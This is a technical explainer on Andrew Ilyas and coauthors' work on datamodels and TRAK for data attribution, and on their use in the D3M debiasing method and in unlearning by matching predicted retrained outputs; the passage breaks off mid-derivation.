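# Andrew Ilyas and coauthors on debiasing and unlearning with datamodels

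## Predicting a model's outputs from its training data, 2022 to 2023

Data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a trained machine-learning model's outputs. A classifier that sorts photographs into categories such as dogs and cats learns from thousands or millions of labelled examples, but training leaves no record of which examples mattered for which answer. The direct way to find out is to remove some examples, retrain from scratch and see what changes. Retraining a large model more than a few times takes too much computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result without retraining. They call a function that makes such predictions a datamodel.

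Two papers used datamodels to repair models. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, looked for the training examples that make a classifier fail on some groups, removed them and retrained. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, adjusted a trained model until it behaved as if chosen examples had never been in its training set. Both methods depend on predicting what a model would have output if some of its training examples had been missing.

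Andrew Ilyas is a coauthor of both papers and the first author of the 2022 paper that introduced datamodels, which he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He joined Stanford as a fellow in autumn 2024, according to Stanford Statistics' *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*. A profile page, *Andrew Ilyas*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In his doctoral thesis, *From Data, to Models, and Back* (2025), Ilyas describes the broad aim of the work as enabling developers to tell in advance when a model will work and when it will fail, and to understand why. He and three colleagues listed more practical aims for attribution in the abstract of a 2024 ICML conference tutorial, *Data Attribution at Scale*: interpreting and comparing models, curating datasets, and checking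 how stable a learning algorithm is.

### The margin and the linear datamodel

Before anyone can predict a model's output on an input x, they have to pick a number that stands for the output. Whether the model gets x right is the obvious candidate, but it discards how confident the model was, and a yes-or-no quantity suits linear regression badly. The later papers use the margin,

margin = log(p / (1 − p)),

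where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 gives a margin of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. Unlike a probability, the margin has no floor or ceiling, so a sum of many small contributions can't land outside its range. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a slightly different version: the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. The two versions coincide when there are only two classes, and nearly coincide when one wrong class is well ahead of the others.

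Now fix the training procedure, the full training set S and one input x. A linear datamodel for x predicts the margin after training on any subset S′ of S:

predicted margin on x = τ₀(x) + sum of τ_i(x) over the examples i in S′.

The datamodel for an input x consists of the constant τ₀(x) and the attribution coefficients τ_i(x), one for each training example. It depends only on which training examples are present, not on what they contain. Including example i in the training set tends to raise the margin on x if τ_i(x) is positive and lower it if τ_i(x) is negative. Each input has its own datamodel, so a training set of 50,000 images gives 50,000 coefficients per input, plus the constant.

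To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, one adds up their coefficients and subtracts the total from the output predicted with those examples included. Both of the 2024 methods rely on this step. The prediction is for the average model that the training procedure would produce, because two neural networks trained on identical data start from different random weights and can disagree about a particular photograph.

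### Fitting the coefficients by retraining

Ilyas and colleagues got the coefficients by treating the problem as ordinary supervised learning, with subsets of the training set as inputs and margins as labels:

1. Draw many random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction α of the examples (often half).
2. Train a fresh model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record each model's margin on x.
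4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded margins from a list of zeros and ones saying which examples were in each subset.

The regression is a LASSO, which means that it minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

(1/m) · Σ_j [ predicted margin for S_j − actual margin for S_j ]² + λ · Σ_i |τ_i(x)|.

The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training data. Without the penalty, a fit on 300,000 trained models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a fit on 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ. The same trained models can be used for every input, since step 3 can record margins on all inputs at once. If x is a training example, the fit uses only the subsets that leave x out.

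Ilyas and colleagues ran this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and on Functional Map of the World, a set of labelled satellite images. They trained 300,000 models on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on half-size subsets of the satellite images. This was feasible only because the networks were small and the code was fast. One CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds to train on a single A100 graphics processor, and a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day. Including the other subset sizes they tried, they trained about four million networks in total.

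On fresh random subsets of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins correlated with the true ones at r > 0.99. Each true margin was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, which removes most of the randomness of training. The correlation was also computed across many test images, so part of it comes from differences in difficulty between images. Ilyas and colleagues found that the linear relationship persists for individual images, which is a harder test.

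People usually want to remove specific data rather than a random half of a dataset, so a more useful experiment removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, up to 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The groups included the images with the largest positive coefficients for a test image, those with the most negative coefficients, and those that other attribution methods ranked as closest to it. The predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. The fitting procedure did not guarantee this accuracy, because the regression used only random subsets of a fixed size.

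Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to find predictions that depended on a small number of training images. For about a fifth of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images they sampled, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 particular training images, 0.08% of the data, would make models misclassify the test image. They then retrained models without the training images identified for each test image, which confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300. The best alternative method had to remove more than 600 images to flip the same share.

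### TRAK, a cheaper estimator

Training hundreds of thousands of models is practical when each takes 17 seconds, but not when each takes a week. Other methods already existed that needed less computation. The best known, influence functions, use a single trained model to estimate how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They work well for simple models such as logistic regression, but their predictions for deep networks are often poor. In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues, including Ilyas as third author, aimed for accuracy close to that of the regression, using an amount of computation close to that of influence functions.

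Ilyas and coauthors proposed replacing the network with a linear classifier that behaves like it near the end of training, then applying a formula for linear classifiers that statisticians have known since 1981.

TRAK trains a model and takes the gradient of its margin on each example, which measures how much the margin would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Near the final parameters, the margin is approximately a linear function of the parameters, with the gradient as its input. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is the loss of logistic regression. Training the network is therefore locally similar to fitting a logistic regression in which each example's features are its gradient. TRAK uses log(p/(1−p)) as its margin because this equality between the losses holds for any number of classes.

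A gradient has one entry for each network parameter, often millions in total. Park and colleagues shrink it to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, with k = 1,000 or 4,000 in some of their CIFAR-10 runs. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, and the logistic regression depends on the gradients only through those inner products.

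**Apply the closed formula.** Write φ(x) for the projected gradient of the input of interest, φ_i for that of training example i, Φ for the matrix whose rows are all the φ_i, and p_i for the probability the model gives to the correct class of training example i. Then

τ_i(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i).

This is a simplified form of the standard approximation to how a logistic regression changes when one example is dropped. The full version has two more correction terms, which Park and colleagues left out after finding that they made little difference. The first part of the formula is large when the parameter changes that raise the margin on example i also raise it on x. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that many examples share. The second part, 1 − p_i, measures how strongly example i still affects the model's parameters. If the model already classifies an example with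 near certainty, the training loss on that example is nearly flat, so dropping it changes little.

To reduce the effect of randomness in training, Park and colleagues repeat these steps for M models, each trained on a random subset of the data. They average the 1 − p_i terms and the remaining terms separately, then multiply the two averages. Finally, they move every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and set the small ones to exactly zero, consistent with the finding that most training examples have no visible effect on a given prediction.

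The factor 1 − p_i is computed on the training example, but the main text of Jain and colleagues' paper prints the formula with it computed on the input x. Taken literally, that formula would multiply all the coefficients for a given x by the same number, so a training example the model already fits well would count as much as one it still gets wrong if their gradients were similar. The derivation in *TRAK* supports only the version above.

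### Measuring how good the predictions are

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score as a common test for attribution methods. For one input x, they train models on random subsets of the training set and record the actual margins on x. For each subset, they also add up the method's coefficients τ_i(x) over the examples in that subset. The score for x is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the margins, which measures how well the sums rank the subsets from lowest margin to highest. The method's overall score is the average over many inputs. Their experiments used 100 subsets of half the data, five models per subset and 2,000 inputs.

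By this measure TRAK matched the regression-based datamodels while using over 100 times less computation on average, and it clearly beat influence functions and the other low-compute methods on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 with 100 independently trained models and still reached 0.329 with 100 snapshots from only five training runs. These scores are not comparable with the r > 0.99 of 2022, because the new measure never pools inputs and so doesn't reward telling easy images from hard ones. The "actual" margins are also averaged over only five models per subset, which leaves a lot of training noise that no method can predict. Even so, 0.355 indicates only a loose match between the predicted and actual orderings. TRAK's coefficients also correlated at only 0.26 with those of the regression, compared with 0.03 for influence functions.

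The experiments in which Park and colleagues acted on the coefficients seem more persuasive. In the search for fragile predictions on CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 models did about as well as regression with 50,000. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model, mT5-small, on short texts and picked out questions that it then answered correctly. Removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy on those questions by 34%, while removing the texts that state the relevant facts lowered it by only 12%. So the examples that cause an answer need not resemble or support it, and a method that searches by content would miss many of them.

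A rank correlation ignores scale, so it would stay the same if every coefficient were twice as large as it should be. D3M chooses which examples to delete, which mostly requires a good ordering. Datamodel Matching trains a network towards the predicted margins, so errors in their size also matter, and a rank correlation doesn't measure those errors.

### What linearity assumes

A linear datamodel assumes that the effect of removing a group of training examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one. Regression datamodels build in this assumption, and influence functions reach it through a first-order approximation.

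The regression can mispredict the effect of removing examples when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose the margin on x falls by one unit if every copy of a certain image is missing, and does not change as long as one copy remains. With two copies and random half-size subsets, the regression gives each copy a coefficient of about 0.5. It then correctly predicts the effect of removing both copies, but predicts a drop of about 0.5 for removing one, when the true effect is zero. With ten copies, only about one subset in a thousand lacks all of them, and each copy gets a coefficient of about 0.002. The predicted effect of removing all ten is then about 0.02, when the true effect is 1. The same problem arises with any large group of interchangeable examples, such as hundreds of photographs of planes against a blue sky.

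Training on smaller subsets helps datamodels account for redundant examples, because whole groups of similar examples are left out more often, but it also makes it harder to isolate the few examples that an unusual image depends on. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels at several values of α, the fraction of the training set in each subset, and found that each predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others. TRAK trains its models on random subsets partly to handle redundant examples.

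Additivity can also fail in the other direction. If a language model needs one fact from each of two texts to answer a question, removing either text leaves it unable to answer. Removing both has no further effect, but adding the two individual effects counts the same loss twice.

The accuracy of linear datamodels is a little surprising, and Ilyas and colleagues admitted they had "very little justification" for expecting it in deep networks. The evidence that datamodels work is empirical, and when the 2022 experiments removed chosen examples, they removed at most a few percent of the training set. TRAK also assumes that the network is close to linear in its parameters around the end of training. It needs gradients, so it works only on differentiable models. Stopping training early lowers its accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller projection, its score was 0.308 for models trained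 for 25 passes through the data, 0.204 for five passes and 0.100 for one.

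## Removing the training examples behind worst-group error, 2024

A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail often on one kind of input. Jain and colleagues use CelebA-Age as their running example, a set of about 50,000 celebrity photographs labelled "old" or "young". About 40,000 of them show old men or young women, and only 10,000 show old women or young men. A classifier can do well on this data by using gender to predict age, but it will then tend to misclassify old women and young men. Gender is called a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

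Researchers measure this kind of failure by computing accuracy separately for each group (here old men, old women, young men and young women) and reporting the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training on CelebA-Age gives an average accuracy of 78.0% across the four groups but only 56.7% on the worst one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Methods for raising worst-group accuracy differ in how much group information they require. With full information, every image has a group label, both in the training set and in the validation set, a smaller set held back from training. With partial information, only the validation images have group labels, so far fewer images need labeling. With no information, no images have group labels. D3M is for partial information, and a variant called AUTO-D3M is for no information.

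When the group of each training image is known, the simplest remedy is balancing, or discarding images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On CelebA-Age, this removes 30,000 of the 50,000 images. Jain and colleagues suspected that only some of the images in the larger groups increase worst-group error, and that attribution coefficients could identify them.

### How D3M scores a training example

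D3M uses TRAK to estimate the coefficient τ_i(x) of every training example i for every validation image x. It then takes three steps:

1. For each group g, average τ_i(x) over the validation images in that group. The result, τ_i(g), estimates how much training on example i raises the group's average margin.
2. Combine the groups into one number per training example, the group alignment score, giving more weight to groups on which an ordinary classifier has a high loss ℓ_g:

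A_i = Σ_g w_g · τ_i(g), where w_g = exp(β·ℓ_g) / Σ_g′ exp(β·ℓ_g′).

3. Remove every training example with A_i below 0 and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and β = 1. The weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. A training example with a coefficient of +0.03 for the first group and −0.02 for the second gets a score of about −0.0066, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, its score would be +0.005 and D3M would keep it. The example helps the first group more than it hurts the second, but the second group's higher loss gives it enough weight to make the score negative.

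Setting β to 0 weights all groups equally, while a very large β counts only the worst group and ignores a second group that may be doing nearly as badly. Jain and colleagues used β = 1 throughout and did not tune it. This setting gives groups with similar losses nearly equal weights, such as 0.525 and 0.475 for two groups whose losses differ by 0.1.

The cut-off is zero because the datamodel is linear. The predicted margin, averaged over the groups with these weights, is a constant plus the sum of A_i over the remaining examples, so removing every example with a negative A_i maximizes it. On CelebA-Age, this rule removed slightly too many examples. The alternative is to try several numbers of removals, retraining each time, and keep the one that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

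The scores are likely to be rough. An average margin can rise without any wrong answer becoming right. The weights come from the original classifier and stay fixed, although the group losses change as D3M removes examples. The CelebA-Age models also trained for at most five passes through the data, and TRAK's coefficients on CIFAR-10 were much less accurate at five passes than at 25. Averaging over many validation images should cancel some of this noise. D3M also ends by training a real model, so its success can be judged without relying on the predicted margins.

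### AUTO-D3M, for data without group labels

Without group labels, the problem has no general solution, because the inputs that a classifier gets wrong can always be defined as a group, which makes its worst-group accuracy zero. Any solution therefore requires an assumption about which groups matter. Jain and colleagues assumed that the relevant groups are "data-isolated", meaning that the model's predictions on them depend on different training examples than its predictions on all other inputs do.

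If that is so, the groups should be visible in the coefficients. For the validation images of one class, AUTO-D3M puts the coefficients τ_i(x) in a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each training example. It finds the top principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most, and projects each row onto it. Images on one side of a threshold form one group and the rest form the other. D3M then runs as before, with these groups in place of human labels.

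Jain and colleagues set the threshold so that the group with lower accuracy held 35% of the class's validation images. The true share can be very different. In CelebA-Blond, where the task is to tell whether a person is blond, 94% of the blond people are women. If the validation set has the same mix, blond men make up 6% of the blond class, so over four-fifths of the lower-accuracy group must be women.

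The direction of greatest variation may also have little to do with the model's failures. On MultiNLI, a language dataset, Jain and colleagues looked through the components and chose the one that separated examples with negation from those without it. Negation was already known to be the spurious feature, so the AUTO-D3M result for that dataset depended on human knowledge of the bias.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, found a similar weakness when they corrected trained classifiers along a few directions in the network's internal features. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 76.6% when they chose the directions by ordinary principal components. It was 90.1% when they first gave more weight to examples on which the model put low probability on the right answer. The parallel with AUTO-D3M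 is only partial, because they analysed features rather than attribution coefficients.

### Results on four benchmarks

Besides the two CelebA tasks, Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear against land backgrounds and most waterbirds against water. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are more common in the contradictions.

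They compared D3M with several established methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained network's features and refits only the last layer, on a group-balanced validation set. GroupDRO trains the model to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. Subsampling is the balancing described above. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

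| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | none | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
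| GroupDRO | training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M improved on ordinary training by 9 to 44 points. Among the methods that use only validation labels, it performed best on every dataset except Waterbirds, where DFR did better. Jain and colleagues point out that DFR fits directly to the validation set, which for Waterbirds has 133 examples of the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set. AUTO-D3M did about as well as D3M on CelebA-Age and about six points worse on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds.

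Average accuracy, with each group weighted equally, also rose on all four datasets, including from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds. Jain and colleagues say that D3M can preserve accuracy on the original, skewed mix of inputs, but they don't report that accuracy for these four datasets.

The small differences in the table are weak evidence of real differences between the methods. The table has no confidence intervals, and in the checklist attached to the conference version of *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues mention them only for a plot of CelebA-Age accuracy against the number of examples removed, based on ten runs. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran ordinary training on Waterbirds three times, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The MultiNLI figure for D3M is 76.0 in the main table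 and 75.46 in the appendix, where it is less than a point above DFR's 74.7.

### Weak baselines on Waterbirds

GroupDRO's 72.5% on Waterbirds is surprisingly low, since Gourabathina and colleagues list a published result of 91.4% for the same method and dataset. They also list 92.9% for DFR and 86.7% for JTT, compared with 89.0% and 63.6% in the table above.

One difference is that Jain and colleagues used ResNet-18, while the usual choice for this dataset is the larger ResNet-50. But network size can't explain most of the gap, because DFR lost only about four points, and subsampling reached 85.5% with the same small network and the same group labels as GroupDRO.

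The training settings are a more plausible cause. JTT and GroupDRO, which fell furthest, trained at a tenth of D3M's learning rate for at most 20 passes, and may not have had time to learn enough. The settings don't fully explain the drop either, since subsampling used them too and fell less. Whatever the cause, D3M's lead of almost 15 points over GroupDRO on Waterbirds is poor evidence that D3M is the better method. The published scores of GroupDRO and DFR are both above D3M's 87.2%, though those scores probably came from the larger network.

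On MultiNLI, the average and worst-group accuracies for JTT and DFR match the published figures to the decimal. Jain and colleagues probably took them from earlier papers. If so, the methods in that comparison were not all trained under the same set-up.

None of this affects the comparison with ordinary training, which matters more for judging whether the coefficients find harmful data. There appears to be no independent test of D3M as of December 2026.

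### How concentrated the harm is

Jain and colleagues concluded that a few training examples often cause a disproportionate share of worst-group error. Their main evidence comes from CelebA-Age, where they removed examples in order of A_i, most negative first, and retrained at each stage. D3M needed about 10,000 removals, against 30,000 for balancing, and also did better than removing images at random from the whole training set or from the majority groups. The paper's introduction gives a smaller advantage, 2.4 times fewer removals than balancing. That would be 12,500 removals, which may be the number the zero cut-off selects, since that rule removes slightly too many.

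Ten thousand images are still a fifth of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues had flipped many single predictions by removing fewer than 40 images each, so a model's failure on a whole group seems to depend on far more training images than its failure on one photograph.

To see what D3M was removing, Jain and colleagues used CelebA's other annotations, such as hair colour and beards, and averaged A_i within each combination of age label and annotation. The lowest averages included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. They report that many of these images had labelling errors but give no count, and their example is a platinum-blond person annotated as grey-haired. The age classifier isn't trained on the hair annotation, so an error in it can't have caused the classifier's mistakes, although some of the age labels may be wrong too.

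They then removed the five worst combinations entirely and retrained. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, compared with 75.6% for D3M. This cruder method recovers over half of D3M's gain, and a person could apply it with a short written rule. The rest of the gain seems to depend on differences between individual images that the annotations don't capture.

Later work on choosing training data gives mixed support to the idea that a few examples matter most. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of scoring examples to pick a small training subset, using ten datasets with known spurious features. Favouring difficult examples sometimes produced subsets with a weaker spurious correlation, but models trained on those subsets were not reliably better on the worst group. Unlike A_i, none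 of the five scores measures an example's effect on group performance. The result suggests that judging a cleaned dataset by its composition, without retraining a model on it, can mislead.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, had more success without group labels. They argue that ordinary difficulty scores mostly reflect the spurious feature, because networks learn simple cues such as backgrounds first. Their method trains one model that concentrates on the easiest examples, so that it learns the spurious cue, and a second model to learn what the first one missed. Each example then gets two difficulty scores, one for the cue and one for the real content. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. This shows that most of the dataset is dispensable, but not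 that a few examples cause the harm. For that stronger claim, they cite a study which found that a small number of examples with a simple spurious feature and complex real content can be enough to make a model rely on the spurious feature.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, asked a related question: if someone wants a model to lose a whole category of data, such as toxic comments, how much of the category do they have to delete? Write p₁ for the distribution of the unwanted data, p₂ for that of the data to keep and p for that of the edited dataset. The aim is

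KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the second distribution describes data from the first. The edited dataset should describe the unwanted data badly and the rest well. The basic rule is to delete the unwanted samples that lie furthest from the average of the data to keep. For one-dimensional bell curves that are not too far apart, and ignoring constants, random deletion has to remove a share 1 − (1−α)^(1/2) of the unwanted samples, and this rule only 1 − (1−α)^(1/4). At α = 0.75 these are 50% and 29%.

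On real data, a larger share of the samples had to be deleted. To halve a retrained model's ability to recognise the unwanted category, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 85% of the toxic comments, 75% of the spam messages in a text-message dataset, or 50% of the cat pictures in CIFAR-10. Random deletion required 100%, 90% and 80%, respectively. A later version of the work, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (ICLR 2026), concludes that a category's influence is often concentrated in a small subset of its samples, and reports deleting 15% to 82% fewer samples than full deletion. The 82% matches an experiment on synthetic bell curves in the earlier version, where deleting 18% was enough. The real datasets required deleting at least half of the category, which suggests that the concentration in real data is modest.

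### Undocumented biases in ImageNet

The four benchmarks have known biases, but Jain and colleagues also applied AUTO-D3M to ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes that has no group labels. In seven classes, they looked at the images at the two extremes of the top principal component. The component separated pictures of tench, a kind of fish, by whether a person was present, and pictures of cauliflower by whether it was cooked. These splits matched weak points that earlier studies of ImageNet had identified.

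They then repaired the classes twice, once with groups that a person assigned after seeing the pattern and once fully automatically. Worst-group accuracy on red wolves rose from 22.6% to 52.4% with human groups and to 39.3% with automatic ones. On strawberries it rose from 35.6% to 51.9% and 50.5% respectively, and on tench from 78.1% to 86.9% and 80.0%. Accuracy over all of ImageNet started at 64.0% and fell by at most 0.3 points.

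These results are encouraging but rest on few images. Each class has 50 test images, which the evaluation splits into two groups. In a group of 20, each image accounts for five points, so the 30-point gain on red wolves would be six images. With human groups, the zero cut-off removed too many examples, so Jain and colleagues used held-out data to find the best number to remove. The claim that D3M needs no extra tuning therefore holds for the four benchmarks but not here.

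### Conditions outside the benchmarks

Three of the four benchmarks may be unusually favourable to D3M. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), CelebA and Waterbirds have simple spurious signals that vary strongly between groups, which suits methods that are given the groups. Subtle biases spread over many features are harder to remove.

Knowing only some of the groups can also harm the ones left out. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that there is always at least one group whose omission from GroupDRO's list means that either ordinary training does as well on the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted one. They did not study D3M, but the same concern applies because A_i contains no term for a group missing from the validation labels, so D3M can delete examples that group depends on.

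The validation set may also contain very few examples of the groups that need help. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods for correcting image classifiers, including GroupDRO and DFR but not D3M, with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Most of the methods needed group labels, and automatic labelling worked poorly when the minority groups were tiny. The validation sets also had too few minority images to choose settings reliably. D3M leaves few settings to choose if its defaults are used, but it averages coefficients over each validation group, and an average over a handful of images would be noisy. Waterbirds doesn't test this, because its validation set has 133 images of the worst group.

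## Unlearning by matching a predicted retrained model, 2024

D3M ends by training a new model on the remaining data, which may be impractical if the model is large. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining. A company may need it because a user has invoked the European Union's "right to be forgotten", or because some of the data turned out to be copyrighted or mislabelled. Deleting the files isn't enough, because the model's parameters still reflect them. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the aim as a model that is equivalent to, or at least behaves like, one retrained without the data to be unlearned.

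The examples to be unlearned are called the forget set, and the other training examples are called the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, called an oracle model, meets the aim of unlearning perfectly. But a developer who retrained for every deletion request would pay the full training cost each time. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4.

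One way to reduce the computation needed for retraining is to split the training set into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model that used it. But each model learns from less data, which can lower accuracy. And if the deleted examples fall in many parts, the computation needed approaches that of full retraining.

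### Exact and approximate unlearning

Write A for the training procedure, S for the full training set, S_F for the forget set and S_R for the retain set. An unlearning algorithm U takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model. It is exact if, for every forget set,

U(A(S), S_F) has the same probability distribution as A(S_R).

The definition compares distributions because training is random, so even two oracle models differ from each other. Exact unlearning is usually out of reach for deep networks, and Georgiev and colleagues work with a weaker standard called (ε, δ)-unlearning. It requires, for every set O of possible models,

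Pr[U(A(S), S_F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S_R) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of models can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse. Someone who inspects the model therefore learns little more about the deleted data than a retrained model would have revealed. Nobody can check this inequality directly for a network with millions of parameters, so in practice researchers compare the models' outputs.

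In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard for unlearning should depend on its purpose, rather than always being a match with a retrained model. For removing a bias, they want as many errors as possible on the forget set. For privacy, they want only as many errors as a retrained model would make, because an unusually high error on an example can itself reveal that someone deleted it. They also cite a proof that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar parameters, so having the parameters of a retrained model doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything.

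### The missing targets problem

For simple models whose training loss has a single minimum, continuing to train on the retain set eventually produces the oracle model. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and the original model already fits the retain set, so more training on it changes little. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) proved this for the extreme case where a model fits every training example exactly. The gradients of the loss are then all zero, so an update built from them can only add random noise to the parameters. A classifier trained on −log p never quite reaches zero loss, so its gradients are tiny but not zero.

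Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set. They usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set to protect accuracy there. The ascent should stop when the loss on each forgotten example reaches the level it would have under an oracle model, but finding that level seems to require the oracle model. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem.

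The right level of loss also differs from example to example. In a blog post on the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that has to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Even a model that had never seen them might do well on an ordinary sentence about someone making telephone calls and shouting, because other books contain similar sentences. Unlearning should therefore hardly raise the loss on that sentence. Predictions on retained examples can change too. If a retained photograph resembles several forgotten ones, an oracle model may be less confident about it than the original model was.

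Gradient ascent easily overshoots because it moves a confidently classified example slowly at first, then faster and faster. The derivative of −log p with respect to the margin has size 1 − p, which is 0.018 at a margin of 4, 0.12 at 2 and 0.88 at −2. If an example starts at a margin of 4 and the right margin is 2, the derivative is over six times larger at 2 than at 4.

SCRUB, the method that Kurmanji and colleagues proposed, shows the problem in practice. It keeps the original model fixed as a "teacher" and trains a copy of it, the "student". Write d(x) for the KL divergence between the class probabilities that the teacher and the student give for input x. The student minimises

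α · (average d(x) on the retain set) + γ · (average loss on the retain set) − (average d(x) on the forget set),

where α and γ are adjustable weights. The student is thus trained to agree with the teacher on retained examples and disagree on forgotten ones. Optimising everything at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, then finishes with extra passes over the retain set.

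The last term has no end point, because d(x) can grow without limit. For privacy uses, Kurmanji and colleagues added a step called rewinding. They measure the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, then return to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. This is a sensible way to estimate a target without retraining, but gives only one target for the whole forget set.

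Georgiev and colleagues ran SCRUB on a forget set from CIFAR-10 and followed individual examples over ten passes. For each example, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of oracle models and computed how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. For many examples in the forget set, the unlearned models' outputs came close to the oracle outputs and then moved away. This happened at different times for different examples, so any single stopping point was too late for some and too early for others. Hayes and colleagues had already found that examples are unlearned at different rates, and a simple attempt to choose a stopping point for each example did not improve privacy.

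### Oracle matching

Suppose that the oracle model's outputs were available, though not its parameters. Oracle matching uses them as targets:

1. Take the whole forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
2. Look up the oracle model's output on each of these examples.
3. Starting from the original model, run gradient descent on the sum of ‖f_x(θ) − f_oracle(x)‖² over these examples.

Here f_x(θ) is the list of raw class scores that a model with parameters θ gives for input x, and f_oracle(x) is the oracle model's list. The procedure resembles distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's outputs, but the model being trained is already close to the one it is matching.

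Using a squared error removes the need to guess when to stop. For a single score, the gradient is twice the difference between the current value and the target, so it shrinks to zero as the score approaches the target and changes sign if the score overshoots. The same loss applies to forgotten and retained examples, so the method doesn't have to assume which of them should get worse.

Matching an oracle on some inputs doesn't guarantee a match on others. Georgiev and colleagues found that the match carried over to unseen examples in their image classifiers, but it may not in language models. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught language models invented facts and found that judging unlearning by agreement with a retrained model on the questions used in training can favour methods that leave held-out knowledge in place. They studied how to evaluate unlearning,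 not oracle matching itself, but a method that trains on a limited set of targets could have the same weakness.

### Replacing the oracle with a datamodel

Oracle matching alone is circular, since anyone who has the oracle model has no need to unlearn. But it uses only the oracle's outputs on a fixed list of inputs, and a linear datamodel can predict those by subtracting the forget set's coefficients from the output for the full training set. A model trained on the full set already exists, so Georgiev and colleagues start from its actual output:

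h(x) = f_x(θ) − (sum of τ_i(x) over the forget set).

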